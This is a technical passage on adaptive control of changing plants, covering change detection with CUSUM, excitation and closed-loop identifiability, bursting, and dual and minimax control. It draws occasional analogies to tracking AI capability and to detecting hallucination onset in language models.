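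The lag returns as soon as the trend changes. If growth of 5% per step stops abruptly after the estimator has learned it, the estimate keeps climbing and, with these settings, is a third too high 15 steps later. If growth speeds up instead, the estimate falls behind. When the logarithmic growth rate rises by 0.001 per step, as it might in a plant whose progress feeds its growth, the estimate settles (1 − m) × 0.001/n = 0.18 too low on the logarithmic scale, or about 16% below the true value.

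Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters*, prove a general version of this for continuous time. Their estimator obtains the parameter's slope by comparing its current estimate with one stored a short time earlier. Under persistent excitation, the error decays exponentially to zero if the parameter changes at a constant rate. Otherwise, the error stays within a bound proportional to the parameter's largest second derivative. The proof assumes that this second derivative is bounded, which is false under exponential growth because the second derivative grows in proportion to the parameter. The result does not show that a controller using the estimates would keep the plant stable.

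### Detecting a jump

After a jump, the error of a forgetting estimator is multiplied by 1 − m at each step. In the earlier example, a jumps from 1.2 to 2.5 while the estimate is still 1.2, and the closed-loop factor is 1.3. If b is known and noise is ignored, the closed-loop factor drops below 1 after three steps with m = 0.1, and the deviation grows 1.6-fold in that time. With m = 0.01 it takes 27 steps, and the deviation grows 35-fold. The small m that is best for a slowly drifting plant therefore lets the deviation grow much more after a jump than a larger m would.

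A controller can get around this by using a small m in quiet periods and discarding old data when a separate test detects a jump. *On Approximate Dynamic Programming with Multivariate Splines for Adaptive Control* (2016) describes a related idea, a forgetting factor that varies over time, which should track the plant well without passing on too much noise.

The best-known detection test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It compares two hypotheses about each observation: that it comes from the old distribution f₀ or from a new one f₁. The log-likelihood ratio z(t) = log[f₁(y(t))/f₀(y(t))] is positive when the observation fits f₁ better. The test adds these up, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

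W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + z(t))

If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the mean shifts from 0 to μ, then z(t) = μ y(t) − μ²/2. Before the shift, z(t) averages −μ²/2, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, it averages +μ²/2, so the total climbs. This average gain after the shift is the information per sample, I, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions.

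A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed how much speed a given false-alarm rate permits. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain his criterion: it takes the average delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible data before it. If the mean time between false alarms must be at least g, then for large g no test can have a worst-case delay much below

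log(g)/I

CUSUM with a threshold of log g achieves this bound. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is strictly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every g when its threshold is set to meet the false-alarm limit exactly. The bound does not depend on Lorden's pessimistic measure of delay, since Tze Leung Lai derived the same bound for the average delay without taking the worst case over earlier data (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

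With g = 1,000, log g is 6.9. A shift of one noise standard deviation gives I = 0.5, so detection takes about 6.9/0.5 ≈ 14 samples. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives I = 0.005, so detection takes about 1,400 samples.

| Shift in noise standard deviations | Information per sample | Delay, g = 1,000 | Delay, g = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 111 |
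| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

Making false alarms rarer adds less delay than detecting smaller shifts. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with CUSUM's threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore doubles the delay in the table, while halving the shift quadruples it.

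A controller seldom knows the size of the shift beforehand. Lorden also analysed a version of the test that searches over all sizes above a minimum and uses the one that best fits the data. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that, for large g, its delay approaches log(g)/I whatever the size of the shift. The designer still has to assume a family of distributions. If the plant changes without changing the distribution of the measured quantity, I is zero and no test detects the change.

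*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to how soon a monitor could notice that a language model has begun to hallucinate, or state things without support. The monitor reads 33 numbers per token, and a normal approximation gives about 3.5 units of information per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens on average (g = 100), the bound on the detection delay is 1.3 tokens. The formula holds for large g, so this figure is only a rough guide.

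Measurements of capability arrive much more slowly than tokens. If a developer takes one measurement per release and accepts one false alarm per 50 releases, log g is 3.9, and a shift of one noise standard deviation takes about eight releases to detect. This helps explain why analysts could disagree about whether the same index had jumped or become steeper.

In a feedback loop, the information per sample depends on the state. If a changes by Δ, the next state shifts by Δx, so I is Δ²x²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of w. Under near-perfect control x is about as large as the noise, and a change of 0.1 in a again takes about 1,400 steps to detect. The delay does little harm, because the closed-loop factor has moved only from 0 to 0.1. When a jumps by 1.3, the state grows and each step provides stronger evidence. Starting from x = σ, the total information passes 6.9 after about four transitions.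 An estimator can therefore detect instability quickly, but it can miss a change that the current inputs don't bring out, because good control also removes the variation it needs.

### How fast may the parameters change?

Good tracking does not guarantee stability, because the controller acts on the estimates and the estimates depend on the resulting states. A closed loop with several states can be unstable even if it would be stable when frozen at any moment. Suppose one closed loop turns the state (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x₁). Either one alone brings any state to zero in two steps, but alternating between them can double the size of the state at every step. Stability proofs therefore often limit how fast the closed loop may change.

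Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how theorists in the 1980s treated changing parameters as a perturbation that a robust adaptive controller had to withstand, like external disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. One approach, in Anderson and Johnstone's *Adaptive systems and time varying plants*, relied on persistent excitation, which makes the parameter estimates for a constant plant converge exponentially. This convergence leaves enough margin to keep the tracking and parameter errors bounded when the parameters vary.

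Middleton and Goodwin (1988), in *Adaptive control of time-varying linear systems*, proved that the state stays bounded without requiring excitation. Chen and Astolfi, in *Adaptive Control for Systems with Time-Varying Parameters*, say that the work that removed the excitation requirement instead required the parameters to be bounded and to vary slowly on average. A limit on the average rate still permits jumps if they are rare enough. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) restates a special case of a condition that Gerhard Kreisselmeier introduced in 1986. In this special case, the closed loop's total change over any stretch of time may grow no faster than the square root of the stretch's length. Under a steady drift, the total grows in proportion to the length, so even a very slow drift eventually exceeds this limit.

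For model-reference control, Tsakalis and Ioannou (1987), in *Adaptive control of linear time-varying plants*, showed that if the plant's parameters are smooth and bounded and change slowly enough, some smoothly varying controller makes the plant behave almost like the reference model. The adaptive law then has to find that controller. *A New Indirect Adaptive Control Scheme for Time-Varying Plants* (1990) explains that the parameters must change slowly because, in a scheme designed for constant parameters, their changes disturb both the estimator and the controller.

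Adaptive control can handle fast parameter changes if the designer knows enough about them in advance. *On the model reference adaptive control of time varying plants* (1987) relaxes the limit on how fast parameters may vary if the designer knows the frequency or the form of the fast variation. Jerbi and Kamen (1996), in *Robust Adaptive Control of Discrete-Time Systems with Arbitrary Rate of Variations*, write each parameter as a combination of known, bounded functions with unknown coefficients. The functions may change at any speed, but the coefficients must change slowly and stay within a known kind of region. This method suits a machine whose load follows a known cycle. It is less helpful for AI capability because researchers disagree about which equation describes it.

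Chen and Astolfi remove the speed limit altogether with a method they call congelation of variables. The da/dt term that spoiled the stability proof for model-reference control arises because the Lyapunov function contains the moving parameter. Chen and Astolfi replace it with a constant, ℓ. For the plant dx/dt = a(t)x + u, suppose that a(t) always stays within a distance δ of ℓ. The designer needs to know δ but not ℓ, and uses

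u = −(k + δ)x − âx,  dâ/dt = γx²

V = ½[x² + (ℓ − â)²/γ]

The terms with â cancel in the derivative of V, and da/dt does not appear. This leaves dV/dt = (a − ℓ − δ − k)x², which is at most −kx², so the state goes to zero. The controller adapts to the unknown constant ℓ and uses the extra gain δ to counter the variation of a around it.

Chen and Astolfi illustrate the difference from purely robust control with a circuit that contains a resistor of 50, 100 or 150 ohms, whose value also fluctuates by 10 ohms. An adaptive controller needs a δ of only 10 ohms, whereas a robust controller must be designed around 100 ohms and tolerate a deviation of 60, which requires a higher gain and amplifies noise.

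Chen and Astolfi assume that a changing input gain b(t) stays away from zero and has a known, constant sign. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) combines congelation with Nussbaum's technique so that the designer need not know the sign.

The method relies on continuous time, where a designer can always add more gain. In discrete time a fixed gain covers only a window of width 2 in a, which is one reason why the discrete-time theorem of Bartos and colleagues requires the set of possible parameters to be small. Their estimator makes corrections that do not shrink with time, keeps its estimates inside that set, and feeds them to a certainty-equivalent controller. With a small enough step size the state stays bounded, and for constants c₁ to c₄ it satisfies

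Σx² ≤ c₁x(0)² + c₂e(0)² + c₃Σw² + c₄Σ|Δθ|

where e(0) is the initial parameter error and Δθ the parameter's movement in one step. The parameter may even cross the whole set in one step. If it moves by 0.01 at every step, it adds at most 0.01 c₄ per step to the sum. The proof guarantees that the state goes to zero only if the total movement and the summed squares of the noise are both finite.

Bartos and colleagues concede that an exact limit on the set's size is hard to calculate. In their simulation, a drone starts with a wrong value for its inertia and flies in unknown wind. Without adaptation, the drone diverges. The adaptive controller brings it to rest when the wind dies down and prevents it from diverging when the wind keeps switching direction.

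Both of these results allow fast change, but like Miller's proof they hold only inside a bounded set, which a plant that keeps growing eventually leaves. If a parameter starts at the set's lower bound and grows 5% per step, it passes an upper bound ten times higher after 48 steps. The designer can choose a new set before then, but must forecast the plant's growth to choose each new upper bound.

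## Why does good control make a plant harder to identify?

An estimator learns from variation in the plant's inputs and states, and a good controller removes most of that variation. A linear feedback law also makes every input a fixed multiple of the state, so an estimator cannot use the recorded data to separate the input's effect from what the plant would have done without it.

### Two plants that behave alike under one controller

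Under the feedback u(t) = −k x(t), the scalar plant's parameters a and b affect the state only through the closed-loop factor a − bk, so the data determine that factor but not a and b separately. Because u is always −k times x, the second of the two least-squares equations is the first multiplied by −k, which leaves one equation for two unknowns.

With k = 1, a weak plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and a strong plant with a = 3.2 and b = 3 both have a closed-loop factor of 0.2, so they produce identical states and inputs for the same starting state and noise. If the operator cuts k to 0.5, the weak plant's factor becomes 0.7 and deviations still die out, but the strong plant's factor becomes 1.7 and deviations grow by 70% per step. Raising k to 1.5 would also destabilise only the strong plant. The weak plant is stable for any k between 0.2 and 2.2, while the strong plant is stable only between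 0.73 and 1.4.

So if the weak plant turns into the strong one while k stays at 1, the distribution of the state stays the same, and no test on these data can detect the change. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near cancellation makes the change almost as hard to detect. If a rises by 2 and b by 1.9, the factor moves only from 0.2 to 0.3. Each sample then gives about 0.0055 units of information about the change, roughly 1% of what a shift of one noise standard deviation would give. In an AI system, a and b would rise together if a gain in capability made uncorrected departures grow faster and also made corrections work better. Tests under the usual controls could then miss the gain.

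An adaptive controller can also change k on its own. At k = 1, every pair of estimates with â − b̂ = 0.2 fits equally well, including â = 0.3 and b̂ = 0.1. A certainty-equivalence controller using those estimates would set k to 3, which destabilises both plants. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), the control theorist Brian Anderson reviews several such problems and argues that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control. He points out that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change of controller that the algorithm recommends may cause instability.

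### How much variation is enough?

Persistent excitation makes "enough variation" precise. For the scalar plant, it requires a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t and every pair (v₁, v₂) with v₁² + v₂² = 1,

Σ [v₁x(s) + v₂u(s)]² ≥ α, summed from s = t to t + T

Each pair (v₁, v₂) is a direction in which the estimates (â, b̂) could be wrong, and the sum measures how strongly an error in that direction would show up in the data. Under u = −kx, the sum is zero in the direction of (k, 1). Moving the estimates in this direction changes no prediction, and when k = 1, the move leads from the weak plant to the strong one. The condition must hold in every window, so a single burst of variation at the start does not count as persistent.

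The number of parameters that an input can determine depends on how many frequencies it contains. Suppose the output is b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1). A constant input determines only the sum b₁ + b₂. A sine wave determines both parameters, because we can measure the change in its amplitude and the shift in its phase. In general, m sine waves of different frequencies determine 2m parameters, and a constant term adds one more. One sine wave is therefore no longer enough once the plant acquires a third parameter.

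The size of the variation matters too. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy that, for one class of adaptive controllers, all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Otherwise, some disturbances can drive the controller's parameters to infinity.

### Identifying a plant in closed loop

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, separate two conditions for successful identification. A model structure is identifiable if no two parameter settings give the same predictor. Data are informative if they can distinguish any two predictors the structure allows. The scalar model is identifiable, but the data it produces under u = −kx are not informative. In closed loop, informativeness depends on the controller's complexity and the amount of excitation from outside the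 loop, and Gevers and colleagues show that more of one can make up for less of the other.

According to lecture slides from Linköping University, correlation and standard spectral analysis give biased estimates in closed loop because the input reacts to the noise. In the extreme case u = −kx, dividing the state by the input gives −1/k, which describes the controller, not the plant. The prediction-error method, which picks the parameters that best predict the next output, avoids this bias if the data are informative and the model structure is flexible enough.

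*MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, by Zhu, Yan and Zhu, lists three standard ways to make closed-loop data informative: add a test signal, put a delay in the feedback, or use a nonlinear controller, such as one that switches between settings.

Adding a test signal makes the input u = −kx + r, where r is random with standard deviation s. Since r varies independently of the state, its effect on the next state can be used to estimate b. After N steps, the standard error of b̂ is σ/(s√N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise w. If s is a tenth of σ, 400 steps bring the standard error to 0.5, enough to tell b = 1 from b = 3. The test adds 1% to the variance of the state in the weak plant and 9% in the strong one. Doubling s cuts the test to 100 steps and quadruples the added variance, so the added variance summed over the test stays the same. A short, strong test is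 therefore better if the plant is changing.

If the feedback is delayed by one step, so that u(t) = −k x(t−1), the next state is a x(t) − bk x(t−1) + w(t). Then a and b affect separate terms, so noise alone is enough to estimate both. But a delayed gain can stabilise the plant only if a is below 2, so it would lose control of the strong plant.

Söderström and colleagues proved in 1976 that data from a plant with m inputs and p outputs are informative without a test signal if the operator switches between at least 1 + m/p different linear controllers. The scalar plant therefore needs two. Gains of 1 and 0.9 give factors of 0.2 and 0.3 in the weak plant and 0.2 and 0.5 in the strong one, so the switch is safe in both. Because the gains are so close, matching the precision of the 400-step test takes about 700 steps at each gain. Switching to k = 0.5 would be much quicker but would destabilise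 the strong plant.

Zhu and colleagues tried switching between controllers in a simulated industrial process with three inputs and two outputs, where the controller replans its inputs at every step. Over 100 runs of 30,000 samples, data from one fixed controller gave poor models, while data from switching controllers gave accurate ones. Control did not get worse during the test, because they had picked a better setting to switch to in a preliminary trial. This is possible only when the original controller is badly tuned, as it was here. The simulated process was also stable without control and did not change during the test.

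They also describe how a common check of the resulting model fails in closed loop without a test signal. Engineers often judge a model by how well it reproduces the output from the recorded inputs alone. Even a perfect model leaves an error equal to the disturbance. Good control makes the output smaller than the disturbance, so the perfect model's relative error exceeds 100%.

### Bursting

Poor excitation can also make a working controller unstable for a time. Engineers call this bursting, and Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, analysed how it arises. Annaswamy and Fradkov retell his example, in which a controller has to hold the output y of a scalar plant at 1. With the control law u = −θ₁y + θ₂, the output follows

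y(t+1) = (a − bθ₁) y(t) + bθ₂

Let a = 1.2 and b = 1. The ideal values are θ₁ = 1.2 and θ₂ = 1, but an output of 1 stays at 1 for any values with θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.2. During quiet operation, the controller's parameters can therefore drift along this line without causing a tracking error, and small disturbances can push them along it. Nothing looks wrong until θ₁ passes 2.2, where the closed-loop factor 1.2 − θ₁ drops below −1 and every deviation changes sign and grows at each step.

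The table shows what happens when a disturbance moves the output to 1.1 after the parameters have drifted to θ₁ = 2.5 and θ₂ = 2.3. After each step, the update rule compares the input the controller applied with −θ₁y(t) + θ₂y(t+1), the input its parameters imply for the observed change in output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

| Step | Output (target 1) | θ₁ | θ₂ | Closed-loop factor |
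|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.50 | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.39 | 2.39 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.59 | 2.07 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 2.18 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.88 | 1.27 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.13 | 1.32 | 1.24 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.09 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 1.10 | −0.09 |

The swings provide the missing excitation, and within seven steps the parameters are close to their ideal values. The output is then almost constant again, so the drift can restart.

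*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) gives an example in which a disturbance helps the controller at first. The plant is dy/dt = u + d, and the controller should make it follow dy/dt = −y + r. While the output is small, the disturbance d equals −5y, which acts like strong stabilising feedback, so the controller compensates by moving towards u = r + 4y. When the disturbance disappears, that law gives dy/dt = 4y + r, which is unstable. In simulation, large bursts occurred at the start of each period with a large command, and they did not die out with time.

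A changing plant can produce a burst without any disturbance. Suppose that y = θw, where w is a measured signal, and that w stays at zero while θ climbs from 1 to 3. The prediction error is zero throughout, so the estimate stays at 1. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to such drift. When w returns to 1, the prediction is off by 2. With slower growth, the same error follows a longer quiet period. Tsakalis proves that, for a broad class of estimators, even arbitrarily slow drift can cause recurring errors as large as the width of the permitted parameter set times the size of the signal. Widening the set to leave room for growth therefore also raises the worst-case error.

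### Repairs and their costs

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the prediction error is below a threshold, which the designer sets above the largest expected disturbance. In Tsakalis's simulation, with disturbances of up to 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, the dead zone greatly reduced the bursts. But the tracking error stayed close to 2 whenever the command was large, because the controller had stopped learning before its parameters were right. A dead zone also hides growth in the plant. When the signal w is 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 lets θ move by up to 6 before adaptation resumes. Tsakalis proves that, for a changing plant, dead zones guarantee no tighter limit on the peak error than the permitted set already does.

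Leakage pulls the estimate towards a fixed value θ₀ at every step, which prevents it from drifting without limit. If the data pull the estimate towards the plant's true value θ with strength m and leakage has strength λ, the estimate settles at (mθ + λθ₀)/(m + λ). Suppose θ₀ is 1 and the plant has grown to θ = 3. With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the estimate is 2.8. If the signals weaken until m is 0.01, it falls to 2, although the plant hasn't changed. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) adds a similar pull towards a constant value to an estimator that fits a moving window of recent data. Without it, the parameter estimate diverged while the data were uninformative, and the state estimates went wrong each time informative data returned. Leakage does not always prevent bursts, and *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites work by Costa on bursting in systems that use it.

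Projection keeps the estimates inside a bounded set, which limits the size of bursts but does not prevent them. Tsakalis reduced the bursts further by shrinking the set as data arrived, so that it contained only parameters consistent with all past measurements and a known noise bound. The tracking error then went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent, but this guarantee holds only for constant plants. The scheme never discards old measurements, so data from the weak plant would permanently rule out the strong plant's parameters. Once the plant had changed, the constraints could also contradict each other and force a restart.

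The simplest fix is to freeze adaptation whenever the signals are too weak to be informative. This completely protects the estimates if the plant is constant. But if a plant's parameter grows by 5% per step, the estimate will be about half the true value after 14 frozen steps. If adaptation resumes only when the signals grow, the controller may not start correcting the estimate until the plant is already unstable.

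### Excitation once instead of always

Recent work requires only finite excitation, meaning that the inequality above has to hold in one window rather than in every window. Concurrent learning stores informative past measurements and replays them to the estimator alongside new ones. For a constant plant, two stored transitions in different directions are enough to determine a and b, even if later operation provides no excitation.

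This method becomes unreliable when the plant changes. Suppose the store contains two noise-free transitions from the weak plant, one from state 1 with input 0 to state 1.2, and one from state 0 with input 1 to state 1. The plant then becomes the strong one while k stays at 1. New data determine only a − b, which is still 0.2, so the estimator stays at a = 1.2 and b = 1 with no prediction error. Without the store, it would at least be clear that the data did not determine a and b. If instead only a changes, from 1.2 to 1.7, the new data contradict the store. Least squares then splits the discrepancy equally between a and b. As more transitions arrive at k = 1, the estimates approach â = 1.45 and b̂ = 0.75, not the true values of 1.7 and 1. Deleting old data avoids this but restores the need for fresh excitation. At 5% growth per step, a stored measurement is about 10% out of date after two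 steps.

Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, plan the excitation in advance. Their method applies a sum of sine waves, with amplitudes that use as little energy as possible, and computes beforehand how much uncertainty can remain. A controller that depends on the resulting estimates then takes over, with a high-probability performance guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the plant does not change, so each measurement adds information that never expires. If a parameter instead takes a random walk with variance q per step, the error variance of its estimate grows by q per step once exploration ends. With q = 0.0001, an error variance of 0.01 doubles after 100 steps, and the plant needs another round of exploration.

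## When should a controller experiment on a plant that keeps changing?

A test signal disturbs the plant now and improves control later. The best signal therefore depends on how uncertain the controller's model of the plant is and on how long new estimates stay valid. Feldbaum's series of articles on dual control, published in 1960 and 1961, gave the general method for finding this signal.

### Beliefs as part of the state

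Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, applied the method to one of the simplest plants that leave something to learn, the scalar plant with a = 1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The gain b is constant but unknown. Suppose that the noise has variance 1 and that the controller's beliefs about b form a normal distribution with mean b̂ and variance P. Writing x⁺ for the next state, the beliefs after an input u are again normal, with

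P⁺ = P/(1 + Pu²)

b̂⁺ = b̂ + [Pu/(1 + Pu²)] (x⁺ − x − b̂u)

Feldbaum's idea was to treat the triple (x, b̂, P) as the state. The controller knows all three numbers, and the probabilities of their next values depend only on their present values and the input. Controlling a plant with an unknown parameter thus becomes controlling a larger plant with no unknown parameters, and dynamic programming applies. Let Vₙ be the lowest expected sum of squared states over n remaining steps, with V₀ = 0. Then the Bellman equation reads

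Vₙ(x, b̂, P) = min over u of E[(x⁺)² + Vₙ₋₁(x⁺, b̂⁺, P⁺)]

The input steers x⁺ and also affects P⁺, because a larger input of either sign leaves less uncertainty about b. Feldbaum called this the dual effect.

### Caution and probing in the integrator

With one step left, the best input is Åström's cautious one, −b̂x/(b̂² + P), and the expected cost is

V₁ = 1 + x²P/(b̂² + P)

Caution alone can stop a controller from learning. If b̂ = 0, the cautious input is zero, so P and b̂ don't change and the next input is also zero. Engineers call this turn-off. The certainty-equivalent input, −x/b̂, instead grows without limit as b̂ approaches zero.

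Probing appears with two steps left, because the first input can now improve the second. Take x = 3, b̂ = 0 and P = 1. Averaging V₁ over the possible outcomes of the first step gives these expected squares:

| First input | Square after step 1 | Square after step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| 1.2 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 19.6 |

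The best first input has a magnitude of about 1.2, and its sign doesn't matter because the controller has no information about which direction is right. This input makes the next state worse on average but the one after that much better. Probing lowers the sum even at x = 0, where there is nothing to correct.

If the gain changes, each step adds some variance q to P. A controller that has turned off then becomes less certain at every step, which makes it more cautious and keeps it off. In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) studied the integrator with a time-varying gain and found that an approximate dual controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

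Probing is useless if the controller's inputs cannot affect how accurately it estimates the plant's state or parameters. They cannot when the plant is linear, its parameters are known and the state measurements have Gaussian noise with fixed variance. Certainty equivalence is then optimal for quadratic costs. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), a dual effect returns if the measurement noise depends on the state, because the controller can then influence how precise its measurements are.

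Even an input that changes the variance may have no effect on expected future costs. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) consider a plant without a state, whose output is an unknown parameter times the input, plus noise. They prove that information has no value exactly when the future cost J satisfies a heat equation, ∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂b̂² in the notation used here. The cost b̂² + P satisfies it, because a measurement lowers P by as much as it raises the average of b̂². The ratio P/(b̂² + P) in V₁ does not.

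### Why the Bellman equation is rarely solvable

The minimum cost with two steps left involves averaging a ratio over a normal distribution, and each further step nests another average inside a minimisation. Even for the plant without a state, the problem generally has no closed-form solution, so researchers compute the cost on a grid. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, used 9,801 combinations of mean and variance and tried 401 inputs at each. The computed input was larger than the certainty-equivalent input when the estimate was small and uncertain, and the difference shrank as the variance fell.

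That problem had one unknown parameter, but the scalar plant with unknown a and b takes six numbers to describe: the state, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 100 values for each has a trillion points. With ten unknown parameters, the beliefs alone take 65 numbers. If the beliefs aren't normal distributions, there may be no fixed set of numbers that can describe them.

### Approximate dual controllers

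*Adaptive dual control* describes how many approximations start from a cautious controller and add a term to its cost function for the quality of the estimates. For the integrator, the controller could minimise E[(x⁺)²] + λP⁺. At b̂ = 0 and P = 1, λ = 6 gives an input of 1.2, the same as the exact solution with two steps left. With b̂ = 0, the controller probes only if P exceeds 1/λ. This is useful when the gain drifts, because P rises while the input is small until probing restarts by itself. But the designer has to choose λ, and the right value depends on how long the plant will run and how quickly it changes.

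Other methods differ in how they measure and reward learning. *The Adaptive LQ Regulator* (2019) adds a "probing risk", the entropy of the controller's final beliefs, to the ordinary "operating risk". Dayan and Sejnowski derived bonuses for uncertain actions in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* and tested them in mazes whose barriers can move, where a program has to recheck routes it once found blocked. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) puts such a bonus into a quadratic cost, so the usual way to design a linear controller still works. Klenske and Hennig extended an older approximation to plants described by modern regression methods in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

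Targeted exploration designs the test signal to reduce uncertainty in the parameters that matter most for the controller. Random noise excites every direction equally, including those in which an error would hardly change the best input. A targeted method first predicts how much each possible signal would shrink the uncertainty, then chooses the one that gives the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. Such methods usually assume a fixed plant, as do the planned sine-wave tests of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues.

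*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a moving target, using the example of a car whose most efficient speed depends on unknown road conditions. The expected squared distance from the unknown optimum is the squared distance from its estimate plus the variance of that estimate, so minimising it combines steering and learning without a separate bonus for exploration. The method takes at most 83 microseconds per decision on a vehicle's processor. It looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't count the benefit of information at later steps.

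### Rantzer's minimax controllers

The control theorist Anders Rantzer, in *Dual Control*, lists two limitations of the probabilistic approach: prohibitive complexity and poor robustness to wrong assumptions about the plant's structure. He replaces the probabilities with a game in which an imagined opponent chooses the plant's parameters and the disturbances. The controller minimises, and the opponent maximises, the expected value of

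Σ x(t)² − γ² Σ w(t)²

If this value has a finite limit, the sum of the squared states is on average at most that limit plus γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances, so a smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solved the Bellman equation of one such game exactly. In the scalar case, a is either α or −α, b is either 1 or −1, and inputs carry no penalty. The smallest possible γ is α + √(1 + α²). For α = 1.2 this is 2.76, and the guarantee becomes

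E Σx² ≤ 4.3 x(0)² + 7.6 Σw²

No fixed linear feedback can stabilise all of these plants. Rantzer's controller compares the evidence for the most likely parameters with 2α²x². It applies the certainty-equivalent input if the evidence is larger and randomises otherwise. At the start, with no evidence, it can apply 1.2x or −1.2x with equal probability. One choice cancels the state and the other makes it 2.4 times as large, so the expected square is 2.88x², twice what it would be with no input. The result then shows which sign is right, unless a large disturbance hides it. A fixed first guess would do worse, because the opponent could always choose the plant for which it is wrong. In a simulation with 100 states, the controller needed almost exactly 100 steps to bring the error under control. Rantzer notes that two inequalities in the proof still need elaboration.

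Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, allows a wider range of input gains for plants with several states and a single input, but assumes that the rest of the plant is known. For these plants he solves a Bellman inequality, which gives an upper bound on the cost but doesn't show that the controller is optimal. The simulated plant has one stable and one unstable direction, and starts close to the stable one. The controller does nothing for three steps because exploration isn't yet worthwhile, then randomises its input once and quickly learns the gain. Tomas Meijer and Rantzer survey this and related work in *Dual control: On exploration-exploitation in linear systems*, for the 2027 *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*.

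Both solutions assume a plant that stays the same, and the 2025 paper describes its parameters as "unknown but constant". The controllers summarise the past in a sum that never discounts old data. Suppose that a = 1.2 is known, that b is 1 for 1,000 steps and then flips to −1, and that a controller always acts on the sign that best fits all the data. With unit noise, each step before the flip adds about 5.76 more squared error for b = −1 than for b = 1, so the gap is about 5,760 when the flip happens. The controller then keeps acting on the old sign, and the state grows by a factor of 2.4 per step. The new data outweigh the old after five steps, when a deviation of 1 has grown to about 80. The failure is larger after a longer period of good control. If the flip comes after 100,000 steps, the controller takes eight steps to switch, and the deviation reaches about 1,100.

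Forgetting limits this, and a minimax design can include it. *Minimax Dual Control with Finite-Dimensional Information State* treats an integrator whose controller measures the size of the state but not its sign. Its simple policy computes the size of the feedback gain in advance, while the sign is "learned, forgotten, and relearned online". The policy has a guaranteed limit on how much it amplifies disturbances, but the gain itself does not change in this example.

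### Regret on a fixed plant

Regret is the extra cost a learning controller incurs compared with one that knew the plant from the start. Learning theorists study how regret grows with the number of steps T, usually in linear-quadratic control, where the plant is linear and the cost is the squared state plus a multiple of the squared input.

How much exploration a plant needs depends on whether the errors that feedback hides affect the best gain. If the cost is x² alone, the best gain is k = a/b. Data collected under that gain cannot reveal a shift in (a, b) along the direction (k, 1), but such a shift leaves a/b unchanged, so the controller loses nothing by missing it. If the cost is x² + u², a plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 has a best gain of 0.79. A plant with a = 1.99 and b = 2 behaves identically under that gain, but its own best gain is 0.88. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026),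 this difference separates problems where regret grows with the logarithm of T from those where it grows with √T.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Set the noise variance and all cost constants to 1. A test signal with variance s² costs s² per step. An estimation error costs its square, because the cost is flat near the best gain, and the error variance is 1 divided by the sum of all the s² so far. If s² = 1/√t, that sum is about 2√t, so the loss at step t is

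1/√t + 1/(2√t) = 1.5/√t

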